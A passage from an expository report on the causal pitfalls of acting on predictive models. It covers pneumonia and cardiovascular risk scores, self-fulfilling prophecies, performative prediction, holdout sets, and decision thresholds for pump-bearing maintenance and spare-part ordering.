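Nobody used the score that way. The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home. The team kept the networks out of its planned clinical trial and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but a person could find and change the association.

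Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. Researchers usually test a model on patients whose records they left out of its training, and here the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. So a model that had learned the dangerous rule would have scored better than one that hadn't. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that acting on a forecast can even cause harm that makes the forecast look accurate.

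*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same case, describes this explanation only as probable and adds that people with asthma may notice trouble breathing and seek help sooner. If so, some of their advantage would remain without intensive care, and sending them home would do less harm than in the example above. This uncertainty also makes the model hard to correct. Setting the weight on asthma to zero treats these patients as if they didn't have asthma, which still understates their risk. The right weight depends on how they fare without intensive care, and if nearly all of them received it, the records contain very little about that.

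### What a forecast assumes about treatment

The pneumonia models ignored treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues explain in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) that such a model estimates risk "under current care", meaning the risk if doctors go on treating patients as they did in the data. They use the term "causal blind spots" for the mistakes that follow when people read this estimate as the risk without treatment.

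QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins, has this problem. It estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers did not account for some people in the data starting statins during those years. A patient's score might be low because similar people later took the drug the doctor is now thinking of withholding. The same mistake can happen in a factory. If technicians have always greased noisy bearings, a model trained on the plant's records will predict that noisy bearings rarely seize, and a manager may conclude that the greasing is unnecessary.

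Developers might try to avoid this by adding treatment as a model input, so that a doctor can switch it off and compare the results. Van Geloven and colleagues try this with PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. If the input changes to "no medication", the risk falls to 11%. Doctors prescribe the medication to people who already have health problems, and the model lacks some of that history, so taking the medication acts as a sign of poor health and is probably not the cause of her higher risk. Statisticians call this confounding: something outside the model influences both the treatment and the outcome.

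The way researchers select patients can also produce misleading comparisons. In several models of heart patients, obese patients were less likely to die than others. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so patients who developed heart disease without being obese were more likely to have some other cause, possibly a more dangerous one. Gaining weight would not protect them from that other cause.

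A model can also mislead when it adjusts for consequences of the thing under study. In a British study of more than 17 million adults, smokers appeared less likely to die of COVID-19 after the model adjusted for factors that included respiratory disease. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the adjustment removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The researchers warned against interpreting the results causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France nearly excluded smokers from its policies to shield vulnerable people.

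Developers can instead train a model only on people who did not receive the treatment. This again gives about 11% for the woman in New Zealand, because people who don't take blood pressure medication tend to be healthier than she is. Training only on treated people has the opposite problem. A review of 58 forecasting studies on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, found that all of them used only patients who had received it. The stated main purpose of 11 of these studies was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO.

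Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state the treatment conditions under which each forecast holds. A model meant to guide treatment should estimate the risk under each option. For the factory pump, it might forecast a 30% chance of a seizure within 14 days if the bearing is left alone and a 3% chance if it is replaced. Van Geloven and colleagues prefer giving both risks to giving only the difference, because a patient whose risk is very low without treatment may not need it, and one whose risk is very high even with treatment may decide against it. *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment* also accounts for the harm a treatment can do. Its models, which use data from two randomised trials, SPRINT and ACCORD, estimate how much intensive treatment reduces a patient's risk of cardiovascular events and death, and separately how much it raises the risk of serious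 side effects.

### Estimating an effect

Nobody can observe the effect of an action on a single case. A pump, for example, either gets a new bearing today or keeps the old one. Researchers have to compare cases that got the action with cases that didn't, and the comparison is misleading if the two groups already differed.

Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the action, so the groups are alike on average. But trials are expensive, and it is usually unethical to withhold care that doctors believe a patient needs. Trials also tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patient, and some participants drop out or stop taking the treatment.

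Measuring an effect also takes more data than measuring a risk. For group A in the table above, measuring the 40% risk to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,300 untreated patients. Measuring the drug's effect with the same precision takes about 9,100 patients, half of them on the drug. Even then, a margin of 2 points would barely distinguish the drug's 2-point benefit from no benefit.

The alternative is to use existing records. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning*, apply this approach to machines and list three conditions:

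- Consistency: the outcome on record for a machine is the one that its recorded maintenance would produce. This fails if the log says "bearing replaced" both for careful jobs and for botched ones.
- Overlap: every kind of machine has some chance of getting each option. This fails if a plant always replaces the bearings on its most important pumps, because it then has no records of what happens to such pumps otherwise.
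- Unconfoundedness: nothing missing from the records influenced both the choice of maintenance and the outcome. This fails if a technician replaced a bearing because of a grinding noise and didn't write that down.

Analysts can check overlap in the data, but they can't test for unconfoundedness, because it depends on factors the data may not contain. They have to ask the people who made the decisions what they based those decisions on. The same problem arises with software that learns whole treatment policies from hospital records.

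Vanderschueren and colleagues tested their method on more than 4,000 maintenance contracts, choosing how often to service each machine. Records can't show how a machine would have fared on a different schedule, so the researchers kept the real machines' characteristics and simulated the breakdowns with formulas. Their method estimates effects for each machine and corrects for the way past schedules depended on the type of machine. Its schedules cost 7% more than the best possible ones, compared with 11% more for an ordinary neural network without the correction and 24% more for a single schedule based on the average effect across all machines.

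In this test, tailoring the schedule to each machine saved more than correcting for past decisions did. But the test favoured the method, because the simulated breakdowns depended only on recorded characteristics, the schedule and random noise, so no hidden factor could bias its results. The formulas also assumed that extra maintenance always reduces breakdowns.

An estimate of the effect from biased records may still be better than no estimate. To simulate bias, Sharma and Wilder removed treated people who had done well and untreated people who had done badly from their trial data. Choosing whom to treat by the resulting estimates often still worked better than choosing by risk, even when the bias was fairly severe. This was true only where the original data allowed good estimates, and the bias in a real hospital's records may be worse than the simulated bias.

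### When risk is enough

This can be less of a problem in maintenance than in medicine. Engineers know how bearings wear out and can take a replaced bearing apart to confirm the damage, so they don't need a randomised trial to learn that a new bearing is less likely to seize than a worn one. If replacement removes nearly all of the risk on every pump, the pumps at highest risk benefit most, and a forecast of failure is enough to rank them. In such cases, waiting for a causal study would only delay useful repairs.

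Maintenance can also do damage. Vanderschueren and colleagues note that researchers have studied effects ranging from "perfect" maintenance, which makes a machine as good as new, to "worst" maintenance, which makes it fail. If one job in 20 introduces a fault, as in the earlier example, replacement still lowers a 50% risk of seizure by 40 points, but it raises a 2% risk to about 5%. Replacement makes seizure more likely when the original risk is below about 5.6%, so the harm falls on healthy pumps that the software flagged by mistake.

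If the chance of a botched job is the same for every pump, the plant can still rank pumps by risk and only has to raise its threshold for replacement. Ranking by risk becomes unreliable if the pumps most likely to fail are also the hardest to repair. For example, an old pump might have a 60% risk of seizing and a corroded housing that makes one job in four go wrong, while a newer pump has a 45% risk and one job in 50 goes wrong. Replacement lowers the old pump's risk by 29 points and the newer pump's by 38.5. If a seizure costs $60,000 and a replacement $20,000, software that ranks by risk would replace the old pump first, even though that job loses $2,600 on average and replacing the newer pump saves $3,100.

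Misdiagnosis is a more serious problem for the objection, because knowing that new bearings work doesn't help if the vibration comes from, say, a damaged motor. Suppose the bearing isn't the cause in four in ten of the failures that the model correctly forecasts. A new bearing then prevents only 54% of seizures instead of 90%, and the action threshold rises from 37% to 62%. At a forecast of 50%, replacing the bearing now loses $3,800 on average, whereas it would save $7,000 if the diagnosis were always right.

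A wrong diagnosis can also go unnoticed for months. If a misaligned shaft is wearing out the bearing, a new bearing will probably run well for the 14 days the forecast covers, so the plant will record a success even though the shaft will later wear out the new bearing too. A technician who checks the alignment before ordering the job might find the cause, which a more accurate forecast of seizures would not reveal.

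## What acting on forecasts does to the evidence

Before a plant acts on its forecasts, it can check them by waiting to see which bearings seize. Once it replaces every flagged bearing, it can't observe which ones would have seized. The same problem arises with patients who are treated because a forecast flagged them. The system's own records therefore make it hard to check the third premise, that the forecast stays good and the action stays useful once the system is running.

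### What the maintenance log leaves out

Of the 1,000 pumps in the earlier example, 20 are about to fail. The detector flags 18 of them, along with 49 healthy pumps. Suppose the plant replaces the bearings in all 67 and the replacement always works. Then only the two failing pumps that the detector missed seize. The detector's true sensitivity, the share of failing pumps that it flags, is 90%. But the log contains only those two seizures, so the sensitivity calculated from the log is zero.

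A new model trained on this log would treat the warning sign as harmless, because none of the pumps with the sign seized, compared with 0.2% of the others. The plant would then stop replacing the bearings in pumps with the sign, and 18 more pumps would seize. The next log would link the sign to seizures again, and the plant would resume the replacements once it trained a model on that log. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, lists this kind of oscillation among the risks of retraining. If a replacement costs $5,000 and a seizure $60,000, each round without replacements costs the plant about $745,000 more than a round with them.

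Replacements that sometimes fail also distort the log. The worse the repairs, the better the detector looks:

| Share of seizures that replacement prevents | Seizures among flagged pumps | Seizures among other pumps | Recorded sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| 50% | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| 0% | 18 | 2 | 90% |

Only a plant whose repairs do nothing would record the detector's true sensitivity.

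The plant can't solve this by leaving the repaired pumps out of the training data, because they are the only pumps with the warning sign. Similarly, Fybish and Susnjak note that a bank that lends on a model's advice may later have repayment data only for the loans it approved. Adding "bearing replaced" to the model's inputs doesn't help either, because every pump with the sign got a new bearing and no other pump did. Data from before the plant started acting on forecasts don't have this flaw, but they become less relevant as the plant buys new pumps or runs the old ones harder.

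### When patients die sooner and the model scores better

The pump detector looks bad because the action works, but a harmful action can make a model look good by helping to bring about the outcome it forecast. Wouter van Amsterdam and four colleagues give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But their tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so the centre is withholding the treatment from the patients it helps most.

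The centre then checks the model's AUC, or how well it ranks survivors above patients who died. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing tumours and does nothing for slow-growing ones:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
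| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model's score improves because the two groups' outcomes are further apart. For a model with a single yes-or-no input, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the model classifies correctly. The pump detector's AUC by this formula is 0.93 before the plant acts and, if all the repairs work, 0.47 afterwards, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

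Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group fares worse under the new policy than under the old one. They assume that the earlier policy was constant, so that either everyone got the treatment or nobody did. They also assume that the model uses one feature with two values, that treatment now depends on that feature, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one of the two groups then gets different treatment, so any change in AUC must come from that group. This allows them to work out when a change in AUC means harm:

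| What the model forecasts | Who gets treatment now | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome | Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome | Those likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome | Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome | Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

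The cancer centre is in the first row and the pump plant is in the last. A manager who withdrew the pump detector because its AUC had fallen would lose a working system.

These assumptions are restrictive, since most real models use many features and doctors rarely treat everyone alike before a model is deployed. AUC can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a change in the patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore offer the table as a way to look for past harm when nobody tested a model properly, and don't recommend it for evaluating new ones. But in simulations limited to treatments that help on average, harmful, self-fulfilling models appeared even without unusually large treatment effects, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

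Medical forecasts can be self-fulfilling when doctors act on them. Doctors have used scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who seem likely to die anyway. Fybish and Susnjak cite research showing that self-fulfilling expectations in resuscitation decisions affect who survives.

Calibration, the match between forecast risks and actual rates, doesn't show that a deployed model is helping either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, under similar assumptions, that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference. In the pump example, 27% of flagged pumps would seize without repairs. If 27% still seize after the plant replaces their bearings, the replacements didn't reduce the risk.

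A useful model should therefore lose its calibration after deployment, and the direction of the error can indicate whether acting on its forecasts helped or harmed. Fewer pumps seize than forecast, but more patients with fast-growing tumours die. However, this compares outcomes before and after deployment, so anything else that changed in the meantime can distort the result. Retraining also removes the discrepancy. A retrained survival model would predict a 30% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours instead of 50%. It would be well calibrated and have a higher AUC, but the centre would still be withholding treatment from the wrong patients.

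A model that gives separate risks with and without a new bearing avoids part of this problem, because the plant can check the forecasts for pumps it repairs. To check the forecasts without repairs, the plant still has to leave some pumps unrepaired.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) started a branch of machine learning that studies forecasts that change what they forecast. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative" sentence such as "I promise" carries out an action by being spoken. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since then. One of its examples is a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested. In another, a bank charges applicants higher interest because a model rates them as risky, and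 the higher interest makes them more likely to default.

The theory describes such effects with a distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's settings, and D(θ) is the data that the world produces once that model is in use. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D. There are then two reasonable targets:

- A stable model θ_S has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of any θ. On the data it produces, no other model does better, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
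- An optimal model θ_O has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of any θ. Here the comparison tests each model on the data that it would itself produce.

Suppose 60% of a group of patients would return to hospital within a month if nobody helped them. Nurses give more help when the forecast is higher, so the share who return is 60% minus half the forecast. When the forecast is 60%, only 30% return. The hospital retrains the model, which now forecasts 30%, and with less help 45% return. After a few more rounds the model settles at a stable forecast of 40%, which matches the 40% of patients who return.

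If the hospital measures error by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 42.5% is slightly more accurate than this one, with an error of 0.239 instead of 0.240. The higher forecast brings patients more help, so only 38.75% of them return, which makes the outcome a little easier to predict. A forecast of 100% would be best for the patients because it would bring the most help and cut returns to 10%, but it would be wrong for nine patients in ten. The hospital would do better to forecast honestly and decide separately how much help to give.

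According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure and the distribution map are smooth enough. The pump plant's map isn't smooth, because the plant replaces the bearing when the forecast risk is above a threshold and does nothing below it. When the model forecasts a high risk, the plant replaces the bearing and few pumps seize, so the retrained model forecasts a low risk. The plant then waits, many pumps seize, and the next retraining produces a high forecast again. An optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one, because finding it requires knowing how the world would respond to models that nobody has tried. Fybish and Susnjak point out that retraining can also settle on a stable model that performs very badly.

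### Helping more people and learning less

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a system can still learn from people whose lives it changes. In its example, a job centre in Bavaria forecasts which clients will stay unemployed for a long time and offers them training. If the training works, many of them find jobs, and the centre's data now describe people who got help. The German employment agency then wants to use the model nationwide, but the more people the centre has helped, the weaker the guarantees that can be drawn from its data about how the model will do elsewhere.

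Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with a 2% sample of real German employment records. Of the 60,147 people in their data who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had a change in at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that a model retrained on the changed data would have an error on new people at most 0.3 higher than its error on the training data. Error is measured on a logarithmic scale, where always forecasting 50% gives 0.69, so 0.3 is a wide margin. The 3% whose records had changed account for 0.29 of it.

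Rodemann and colleagues then simulated training programmes for between 1% and 50% of another group, assuming that everyone who got training found work. The upper limit on the error rose as more people took part. This doesn't show that the error itself rose, because the limit has to cover a very unlucky case in which people in the sample behave as forecast and the rest of the population does the opposite. The researchers call the exercise a "mere illustration".

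Their practical advice is still useful. An organisation should keep the model trained before anyone acted on its forecasts, because that model has the tightest guarantee, and use the later data to estimate how people respond. This advice assumes that only the forecasts change the population. Bearings and job markets also change for other reasons, and the original model then becomes outdated.

### Ways to recover the evidence

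Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly assign which doctors can use the model, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. This measures the benefit directly, regardless of how the AUC changes. A company with 40 plants could randomly choose 20 to get automatic replacement first, much as Microsoft has compared repair actions on live cloud servers. If engineers can't equip every plant at once anyway, the trial adds little delay. But it needs many plants, because pumps in the same plant share technicians and operating conditions. The result also applies only to the version tested, so a retrained model may need another trial.

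A company can instead permanently exempt a small group from automatic action. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calls this group a holdout set and uses its outcomes to retrain the model. A larger set gives a better model but denies more people the benefit of the current one. The paper describes conditions under which the best size is easy to find, and applies its method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

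Suppose replacing a pump costs $5,000 and replacements prevent nine seizures in ten. Acting on every alarm then saves $637,000 a month if each month is like the first. Leaving a random tenth of the flagged pumps untouched gives up $63,700 of that and yields only about seven pumps, too few to learn much from. A year of this would yield about 80 pumps, enough to estimate their seizure rate to within about 10 percentage points, but it would cost about $764,000. The plant might decide that the estimate isn't worth that much.

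Randomising the timing is cheaper. The plant replaces a random half of the flagged bearings today and the rest tomorrow. In the delayed half, vibration that keeps growing suggests a real fault. If 5% of failing bearings seize within a day, the delay causes about one seizure every two rounds, which costs roughly $27,000 per round. However, a one-day delay reveals only what happens in one day, and some faults take weeks to develop. The method is also useless for emergency braking.

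Engineers can also examine the bearings they remove, which needs no delay. If they find damage in 18 and none in the other 49, then 27% of the alarms were right. Including the two seizures that the detector missed gives its true sensitivity of 90%. The examination takes labour, and someone has to judge whether a worn bearing would have seized within 14 days, a judgement that the forecast can influence. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical analysis, distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from forecasts that change how people measure it. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may mark the same essay more generously, and extra patrols in a forecast crime "hotspot" can record more crime there even if no more crime takes place. A technician who knows that the software flagged a bearing may likewise call ordinary wear a fault, so the examiner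 shouldn't know which bearings it flagged. This requires mixing in some bearings that the plant removed for other reasons. Doctors can make this kind of check less often, although a pathologist can examine tissue after an operation.

Software can also record how likely it was to act. Suppose it leaves some pumps alone at random, one in five of the ordinary ones but only one in twenty of those whose failure would stop production. If an ordinary pump seizes after the software leaves it alone, it stands in for 5 pumps like it, and a critical one stands in for 20. For n pumps,

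estimated seizure rate without action = (1/n) × the sum of 1/q over the pumps that the software left alone and that seized,

where q is the probability with which the software left that pump alone. The recording is cheap, but the method works only if the software really does act at random and q is never zero. If q is 1%, a single seizure counts as a hundred, and the estimate can swing wildly. The plant also has to keep each original forecast and note what the technician actually did. Rodemann and colleagues report that past forecasts are usually unavailable, which prevented them from going beyond an illustration.

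The plant should monitor outcomes, such as seizures and replacements per 1,000 pumps, as well as accuracy. A fall in seizures from 20 to 2 is good news even if the recorded sensitivity is zero. But a new lubricant could also have caused the fall, and only a comparison group can rule that out. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency mostly concerns monitoring how well a model predicts, which would not have caught the harm at the cancer centre.

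### Is it wrong to withhold the action?

Several of these methods require withholding an action that the system would have taken on a pump or a patient. For a pump, the risk is usually financial, unless the pump could seize and injure someone. Withholding an action from a patient looks like letting one person come to harm so that others can have a better model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a question for both clinical and research ethics.

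One reply is that people in a holdout set still get ordinary care from a doctor who decides without the forecast. Another is that retraining on distorted data can also harm patients, by making a model underestimate risk, as the pneumonia models did for people with asthma. That harm is just as real, although the patients are harder to identify than the people in a holdout set.

People are often wrong about whether an action helps. Doctors believed that implanted defibrillators should act fast until the MADIT-RIT trial showed that acting less readily can save lives. Nobody would have learned this if ethics committees had treated the belief as settled. While experts don't know which option is better, a trial wrongs neither group if the participants consent. Experts are usually this uncertain just before a system's first deployment, so hospitals have good reason to run the trial then.

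The objection to holdout sets becomes much harder to answer once a good trial has shown a large benefit. A hospital that still keeps a permanent holdout set is knowingly giving some patients worse care, and their consent may mean little if they don't understand what they are giving up.

The hospital can reduce the harm by randomising only near the action threshold, where acting and waiting have almost the same expected loss. If a replacement costs the original $20,000, leaving a pump alone at a forecast of 40% costs the plant $1,600 more on average than replacing it, compared with $28,600 more at a forecast of 90%. Randomising near the threshold also provides evidence where the decision is most in doubt, but none about the patients at highest risk, whom no doctor would leave untreated. For them, the hospital has to rely on data from before it began acting on the forecasts, and those data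 become less relevant as treatments improve.

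## How a failure forecast becomes a repair job and a parts order

Once a system forecasts that a pump bearing will probably seize, the plant still has to decide whether to replace it, find a technician and a time to stop the pump, and have a new bearing in stock. These steps differ in cost and urgency, so a forecast can justify only some of them.

### From vibration to remaining useful life

Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, a review of recent research, divide predictive maintenance into five stages. For the factory pump, they work like this:

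1. A sensor on the housing records vibration thousands of times a second.
2. Software reduces the recording to a health indicator, a number that changes as the bearing wears. A common choice is the root mean square, which measures the overall strength of the vibration.
3. When the indicator leaves its normal range, the software reports a fault and starts forecasting. Before then, there is no trend to project.
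4. The software projects the trend forward to estimate the bearing's remaining useful life, which is the time until it fails.
5. The software or a planner chooses an action. A technician then gets a work order with the job and the date, and the supplier gets a parts order if the store has no spare.

Estimating remaining useful life requires records of bearings that ran until they failed. Such records are rare because plants usually repair a machine before it fails, and Hamilton and Ali consider this scarcity the greatest threat to the method. Many researchers use public datasets instead, such as NASA's data on turbofan engines, but a model that does well on those may do worse on a particular plant's pumps.

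The estimate is most useful as a distribution, which gives the chance of failure by each date. Suppose three bearings each have an average forecast of 10 weeks, but the forecasts differ in how uncertain they are. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chances of an early failure are:

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Chance of failure within 2 weeks | Chance of failure within 6 weeks |
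|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Almost zero | 0.003% |
| 2 weeks | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 4 weeks | 2.3% | 16% |

If a new bearing takes six weeks to arrive, the plant can safely delay ordering one for the pump in the top row, but not for the pump in the bottom row. A forecast of just "10 weeks" would not show this difference.

### Ordering the spare

Ordering a spare doesn't change whether the pump will fail, so the plant needs only a forecast and the costs to decide when to order. Suppose a spare takes six weeks to arrive and costs $200 a week to store, while a stopped pump costs $10,000 a week. The plant can order today or wait a week and check the forecast again.

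If the bearing fails within six weeks, ordering today ends the stoppage a week earlier and saves $10,000. If the bearing lasts longer, the plant stores the spare for an extra week and pays $200. Let q be the chance of failure within six weeks. Ordering today is better when

q × 10,000 > (1 − q) × 200,

which means that q must be above 200/10,200, or about 2%. At a 10% chance of failure, ordering today saves $820 on average. At 1%, it costs an extra $98. The price of the bearing doesn't matter here because the plant will use the spare eventually. If the plant might scrap the pump first, the threshold is higher.

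In the earlier example, replacing a bearing that might be healthy was justified only if the chance of a seizure within 14 days was at least 37%. The pump in the bottom row of the table has a 2.3% chance of failing within two weeks, so the plant should leave the old bearing running. But the pump also has a 16% chance of failing within six weeks, which is enough to justify ordering the spare today because that costs less than replacing the bearing early.

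Ordering mistakes also cost less than unnecessary repairs. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 49 healthy pumps. Replacing their bearings would waste $980,000, while ordering 49 spares too early would cost $9,800 a week in storage, plus the cash tied up in them. This makes ordering a good candidate for automation.

The calculation assumes each pump needs its own spare. Suppose a plant has ten identical pumps, each with a 2% chance of failing within the lead time. Software that considers them separately would order ten spares. But the chance that at least one pump fails is 18%, and the chance that two or more fail is only 1.6%, so the plant should order one spare and wait before ordering a second.

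### When to replace a bearing that is wearing out

*Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2026) derives rules for ordering and replacing parts. Its ordering rule gives the 2% threshold above, with two small corrections, one of which accounts for failures just after the lead time. If the pump has a further 1% chance of failing in the seventh week, the threshold falls to about 1.5%, because a plant that waited to order would still be without a part for some of that week.

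Their rules are meant to minimize long-run cost per unit of time, which is a component's average cost divided by its average life. A cheap decision can become expensive if the plant has to repeat it often. For example, replacing every bearing monthly would prevent nearly all seizures but waste most of each bearing's life.

At each decision point, their replacement rule compares replacing now with replacing at the next opportunity. Let p be the chance of failure before then, Δt the time until then, and k the long-run cost per unit of time. Let F be the cost of a failure, R the cost of a planned replacement, and m the average time to failure for a bearing that fails in the interval. The rule is to replace now if

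k × Δt < p × [F − R + k × (Δt − m)].

The left side is what the plant saves by using the old bearing for one more interval, and the right side is what it expects to lose from a failure. Suppose a planned replacement costs $20,000, a seizure costs $60,000, and bearings last about 50 weeks, so the long-run cost is about $400 a week. Waiting a week saves $400 but risks an extra $40,000, so the plant should replace the bearing once the chance of failure in the coming week passes about 1%.

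This threshold is far below 37% because a worn bearing needs replacing soon anyway, so replacing it a week early wastes only a week of its life. The 37% came from counting the whole $20,000 as wasted if the bearing would have survived.

The low threshold suits steady wear but not unreliable alarms. Suppose an alarm is right 27% of the time and the bearings it flags wrongly have 50 weeks left. Replacing every flagged bearing gives up an average of $14,600 in remaining life per bearing to avoid $10,800 in expected failure costs, so the plant should wait for another reading. Koutas and Straub acknowledge that their rule tends to trigger action too early because it ignores the option of waiting for more than one interval.

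They tested the rules on simulated components and compared the costs with those of perfect foresight. Without any tuning, their replacement rule came much closer to perfect foresight than the common rule of replacing once the chance of failure exceeds R/F. Tuning both rules on a million simulated lifetimes made them equally good. But no plant has records of a million failures, and with only ten, tuning sometimes made the replacement rules worse. Ordering parts was harder, and the untuned rules for it differed by hundreds of percentage points in excess cost. Tuning usually helped once there were 100 records.

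They also tested the ordering rules on 100 engines from C-MAPSS, NASA's turbofan dataset, repeatedly using 80 engines to train the forecasting model and 20 to test the result. Their untuned rule was best or close to best at every cost ratio they tried. But these engines are simulated too, and the ordering tests assumed a fixed lead time. The paper also treats ordering and replacing separately. In a real plant they depend on each other, because a technician can't replace a bearing early if the spare hasn't arrived.

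### Choosing from similar past cases

Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, which *Management Science* published in 2020, go from data to a decision more directly. Their method finds past cases that resemble the present one and chooses the decision that would have cost least on average across them:

best decision for x = the z that minimises the sum of wᵢ(x) × c(z, yᵢ) over all past cases i.

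Here x is what the plant knows about the present case, z is a possible decision, and yᵢ is what happened in past case i. The cost of decision z in that case is c(z, yᵢ). The weight wᵢ(x) is larger the more past case i resembles the present one. In the simplest version, the ten most similar cases might each get a weight of one-tenth and all the others zero. Another version uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort cases into groups. A past case gets more weight if more of the trees put it in the same group as the present case.

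Suppose a plant is deciding how many bearings to stock for next month. It needed no bearings in four of the ten most similar past months, one bearing in three of them, and two, three and six bearings in the other three. Each unused bearing costs $800 to store for the month, and each bearing the plant needs but doesn't have costs $10,000.

| Bearings stocked | Average cost over the ten months |
|---|---|
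| 1 | $8,320 |
| 2 | $5,880 |
| 3 | $4,520 |
| 6 | $3,680 |

The best choice is six bearings. A planner who forecast demand first would get an average of 1.4, round up to two and pay 60% more. The average is correct, but it doesn't show the rare month when the plant needs six, and that month accounts for most of the cost.

The example also shows a weakness of the method, because a single month determines the answer. Without that month, the best choice would be three. Bertsimas and Kallus found that, with fewer than about 64 past cases, most versions of their method did worse in a simulated shipping problem than giving every case equal weight.

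The researchers also tried the method on the records of a media company that supplies DVDs and Blu-ray discs to shops and ships about a billion items a year. The method chose how many copies of each title to stock, using past sales, film reviews and how often people searched for the title on Google. The researchers replayed 150 weeks, giving the method only the data available at the time. Averaged over almost 20,000 shops, it closed 88% of the gap between a policy without the extra data and one with perfect foresight. At four individual shops it closed 85% to 90%, while forecasting sales first and stocking in proportion closed 40% to 57%.

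This is good evidence that forecasting first can waste useful information, but the size of the gain might be different in a real shop. The test was a replay, and the researchers cut each shop's capacity to a quarter of its real size. They did this because once a title sells out, nobody can tell how many more copies people would have bought, just as nobody can tell whether a replaced bearing would have failed.

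Elmachtoub and Grigas's *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* keeps the separate forecast but trains the model to reduce the extra cost of acting on it, compared with the best decision in hindsight. If a plant replaces a bearing when its forecast chance of failure exceeds 37%, forecasting 10% instead of 30% does no harm because the plant waits either way. Forecasting 40% instead of 35% leads to a needless replacement. The extra cost stays flat until the decision changes and then jumps, which makes it hard to train on, so the paper uses a smoother substitute.

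Training on decision cost makes sense when a forecast has a single use. A plant that uses one forecast for both ordering and replacing needs it to be accurate at failure probabilities near both 2% and 37%. A model trained on decision cost may also have to be retrained when prices change, whereas with an ordinary forecast the plant only has to recalculate the threshold.

### Why automatic orders swing more than demand

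Each order a plant places becomes demand for its supplier. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought nappies at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders varied considerably and the company's own wholesalers' orders varied even more. They named this the bullwhip effect. A sensible ordering rule can cause it even when no one makes a mistake.

Suppose a company uses 100 bearings a week. Every week, its software orders enough to replace what the company used and bring stock to a target of three weeks' forecast demand. The forecast is the average of the last four weeks. One week the company uses 120 bearings. The forecast rises by 5 and the target by 15, so the software orders 135. Four weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 15, and the software orders only 85. Because the company used 20 extra bearings once, its supplier received one order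 that was 35 above normal and a later one that was 15 below.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large this effect is. If demand in each period is independent of demand in the others,

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/n + 2L²/n²,

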